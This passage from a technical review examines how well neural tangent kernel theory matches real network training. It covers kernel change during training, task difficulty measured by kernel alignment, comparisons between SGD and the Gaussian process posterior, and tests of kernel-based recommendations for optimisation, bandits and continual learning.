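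Vyas and colleagues found that, with 4,000 training images, the network improved with width at first and then got worse, while its starting kernel kept improving towards the infinite-width kernel. The decline was clearer in a second task, deciding whether the digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even, where using 1,000 training images allowed widths up to 4,096. Lee and colleagues also found that an intermediate width worked best for convolutional networks without pooling and with the width factor in front.

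### When the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how the tangent kernel of a 20-layer residual network changed over 200 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They compared kernel matrices by the angle between them, which ignores changes in overall size. The kernel changed direction fastest in the first two or three passes, then continued to do so at a slow, steady rate, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

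To test whether the change in the kernel was useful, Fort and colleagues trained the real network for a while, then replaced it with its linearisation at that point and trained that instead. Linearising after three or four passes through the training data gave at most a third of the error from linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 passes, or 15 to 45% of the training time, gave about the same error as training the real network to the end.

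Fort and colleagues also continued training the real network from each point with the smallest learning rate that still let it converge. In the first few passes it still beat the linearised network, so it was leaving its linear approximation even in small steps, and large steps were not the whole cause of the gap. Later the two agreed.

Most of the kernel's fast turning happens in the first few passes through the data, which also determine the region where training will end. If two copies of a network train on differently ordered data from the first pass onwards, they reach solutions separated by a region of high error, but if the copies are made after two or three passes, a straight line of low error joins their solutions.

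Vyas and colleagues dispute the idea that the kernel passes from a fast phase to a slow one. They extracted kernels throughout training and plotted the test error of each against time on log-log axes. For about 140 steps, half a pass through the data, the kernel hardly improved, and the network behaved like its initial linearisation. The error then fell along a roughly straight line, with no slowdown on these axes, until the network had nearly fitted the data. They regard the two sets of measurements as compatible. On linear axes, a quantity that improves by the same percentage with each doubling of time appears to improve quickly at first and slowly later. The two groups also measured different things, since a kernel can rotate without its test error improving.

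Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n examples, extracted its final kernel and refitted that kernel to the same n examples. The result was about as accurate as the network, so kernel regression describes the trained network well if it uses the kernel that training produced. But that kernel depends on the amount of training data. Extracted kernels, each refitted to only 500 examples, kept improving as the network's own training set grew to about a million. When a kernel was extracted after 16,000 or 64,000 examples and then held fixed, its error fell with an exponent of only about 0.1 as more examples were added, because they could refine its predictions but not its features.

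### Which tasks the kernel ranks correctly

A kernel can predict a network's accuracy poorly and still correctly predict which of two tasks is harder for it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) tested this in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* by giving the same CIFAR-10 images many sets of labels. Each set was the signs of one eigenfunction of the network's NTK at initialization, so the eigenvalue determined how hard the task was for the kernel. The networks ranged from a fully connected one to an 18-layer residual network.

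The real and linearised networks both became less accurate as the eigenvalue shrank, so they ranked the tasks in the same order of difficulty. The residual network also took longer to fit the harder labels and moved its weights further. The linearised networks were much more accurate than the real ones on these tasks. In a second set of tasks, the label depended on which side of a hyperplane the input lay, and the kernel determined which directions should be easy. Here the order of difficulty was again the same, but the convolutional networks were much more accurate than their linearisations.

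Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rank tasks by the alignment of the target f with the kernel, which is the average of f(x) Θ(x, x') f(x') over pairs of inputs. The alignment of a normalised eigenfunction is its eigenvalue. The squared norm of f under the kernel is at least (mean square of f)² / alignment, so a target with a low alignment must have a large norm. Alignment is a useful guide to difficulty, but a high alignment does not guarantee that a task is easy, because the target can still contain a small component that is very hard to fit.

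During training, the kernel's alignment with the labels grew far more than its alignment with other functions, which speeds up fitting. When the labels came from the 400th eigenfunction, a linear model with the residual network's final kernel fitted the training data much faster than one with the starting kernel. But it was less accurate on test data, where it did as poorly as the network itself. Kernels extracted after only a few passes had already lost much of their accuracy.

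The same adaptation helped in Fort and colleagues' experiments but therefore hurt here, because the kernel adapted to the training labels rather than to the underlying function. These targets favour the starting kernel by construction, so the result shows that feature learning can hurt, but not how often it does. On ordinary object labels, the adaptation greatly improved some of the networks.

### Do trained networks resemble samples from the posterior?

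Mean accuracy gives little information about the individual functions that training produces. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares the functions directly. It tests whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, finds a function with about the same probability as the Bayesian posterior assigns to it. In the wide limit, that posterior is the Gaussian process posterior with the conjugate kernel.

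They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, repeating the training a million times from different random starts on the same 10,000 images. Each run stopped when the network classified every training image correctly. They then drew a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior, used the signs of the outputs as labels, and counted how often each function appeared in the two collections.

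The collections shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The probabilities of the common functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that the preference for functions that generalise well comes mainly from the random network and only secondarily from SGD.

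The NTK's average test error, 1.69%, fell between the other two, but its distribution over functions matched SGD's less well. Only 65.8% of the SGD runs produced a function that also appeared in 10 million NTK samples. The NTK put much of its probability on a single function with two errors.

The match is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one probability per image. For the distributions to match, then, mostly the same few images need to be hard under both. They also note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when sampling the weights of finite Bayesian networks instead of using the infinite-width approximation.

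*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample the posterior if its gradient noise were the same size in every direction, constant during training and correctly scaled. A theoretical objection to treating SGD as a posterior sampler is that the noise cannot stay constant under squared loss, because each example's gradient is proportional to its error and shrinks as the network fits the data.

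The resemblance may have a simpler explanation. When only the output weights of a wide network are trained, random initialization is enough to make the result an exact posterior sample, without any gradient noise. The claim also cannot hold for every architecture. Pooled convolutional networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10 than regression with their conjugate kernels, so training must have favoured different functions.

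In a small experiment in *Kernel Reboot*, Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026) found that a network and its kernel produced visibly different functions. They used networks with five hidden layers of 256 units that take a pixel's position and return its colour. They hid a circle in the middle of a photograph of flowers and trained on the remaining pixels for 1,000 steps. Inside the circle, the infinite-width NTK had about half the network's mean squared error, but it produced a blur, while the network produced something that looked like flowers.

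### Predictions for optimisation, uncertainty and continual learning

If ordinary networks were close to the kernel regime, the theory would also give reasons to use particular algorithms. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested three of these recommendations in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*.

The first concerns natural gradient descent, which rescales each step so that slow components of the error shrink as fast as the others. A theorem guarantees fast convergence if the kernel matrix at the start is invertible and the network's derivatives change little within the distance the weights may have to move. Wenger and colleagues checked both conditions on a bias-free shallow ReLU network with 16 two-dimensional training inputs, a case the theory covers. The first condition held at a width of about 500, but the second still failed at a width of 10 million.

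The inputs partly explain the failure. After rescaling to length 1, they all lay on a quarter of a circle, where the closest two of 16 random points are typically less than half a degree apart. This makes the smallest eigenvalue tiny and the permitted distance large. The change in the derivatives also shrinks only like m^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold requires a network a million times wider. For a residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the measured change exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so natural gradient descent may still be fast even though the guarantee does not apply.

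The second test concerned bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. A standard rule picks the action with the highest predicted reward plus γ times the prediction's standard deviation, so a larger γ means more exploration. Kernel theory gives a formula for γ with performance guarantees, but its values were so large that the program did almost nothing but explore. On standard benchmarks, this method did worse than every alternative except choosing at random, and raising the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 did best, and a γ estimated from the data came close.

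All of these rules, including the successful ones, used standard deviations computed from the finite network's tangent kernel. The result is therefore evidence against the theoretical formula for γ, but much weaker evidence against using the kernel to compute error bars.

The third test was continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. In the kernel regime the weights barely move, so wide networks should forget less. Wenger and colleagues tested this with a shallow ReLU network on rotated handwritten digits and found that forgetting fell steadily with width and the relative change in the weights approached zero.

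Residual networks on harder image tasks did not follow the prediction. With brief training, forgetting fell as width increased, mainly because the wider networks learned each task less well and had less to forget. Extra width did not reduce forgetting in networks trained to high accuracy, and their weights still moved substantially at widths beyond those in practical use.

### Where the kernel does track training

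Kernels match networks best on small datasets. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and varied the number of training images. Some networks were much more accurate than their linearisations, but mostly on the larger training sets. With fewer images, the network could fit the labels with smaller weight changes, so the linear approximation stayed accurate. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, averaged fully connected networks also matched their kernels, with 45,000 images.

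In the 2026 experiments, greater width also brought Chaudhari and Moura's bias-only networks and Matveev and colleagues' fully connected tanh networks closer to a fixed kernel, but not the convolutional networks. For deep networks with smooth activations, Zhou and colleagues prove that the kernel at initialization approaches its infinite-width limit at a rate of 1/sqrt(m) for all pairs of inputs at once, where m is the width. The comparable earlier result for deep ReLU networks had a rate of m^(−1/6). Halving the error bound takes 4 times the width at the 1/sqrt(m) rate and 64 times at the m^(−1/6) rate.

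The near-linear fine-tuning of language models may be the most practically important case. Simon and colleagues cite work on it by Malladi and colleagues from 2023 and by Ren and Sutherland from 2025. The image experiments suggest why fine-tuning can be nearly linear. Fort and colleagues found that linearising a network after substantial training loses little accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that training increases the kernel's alignment with the task, so the weights should need to move only a little to fit a similar task afterwards. The relevant kernel is then the tangent kernel of the pretrained network, which no arc-cosine formula gives.
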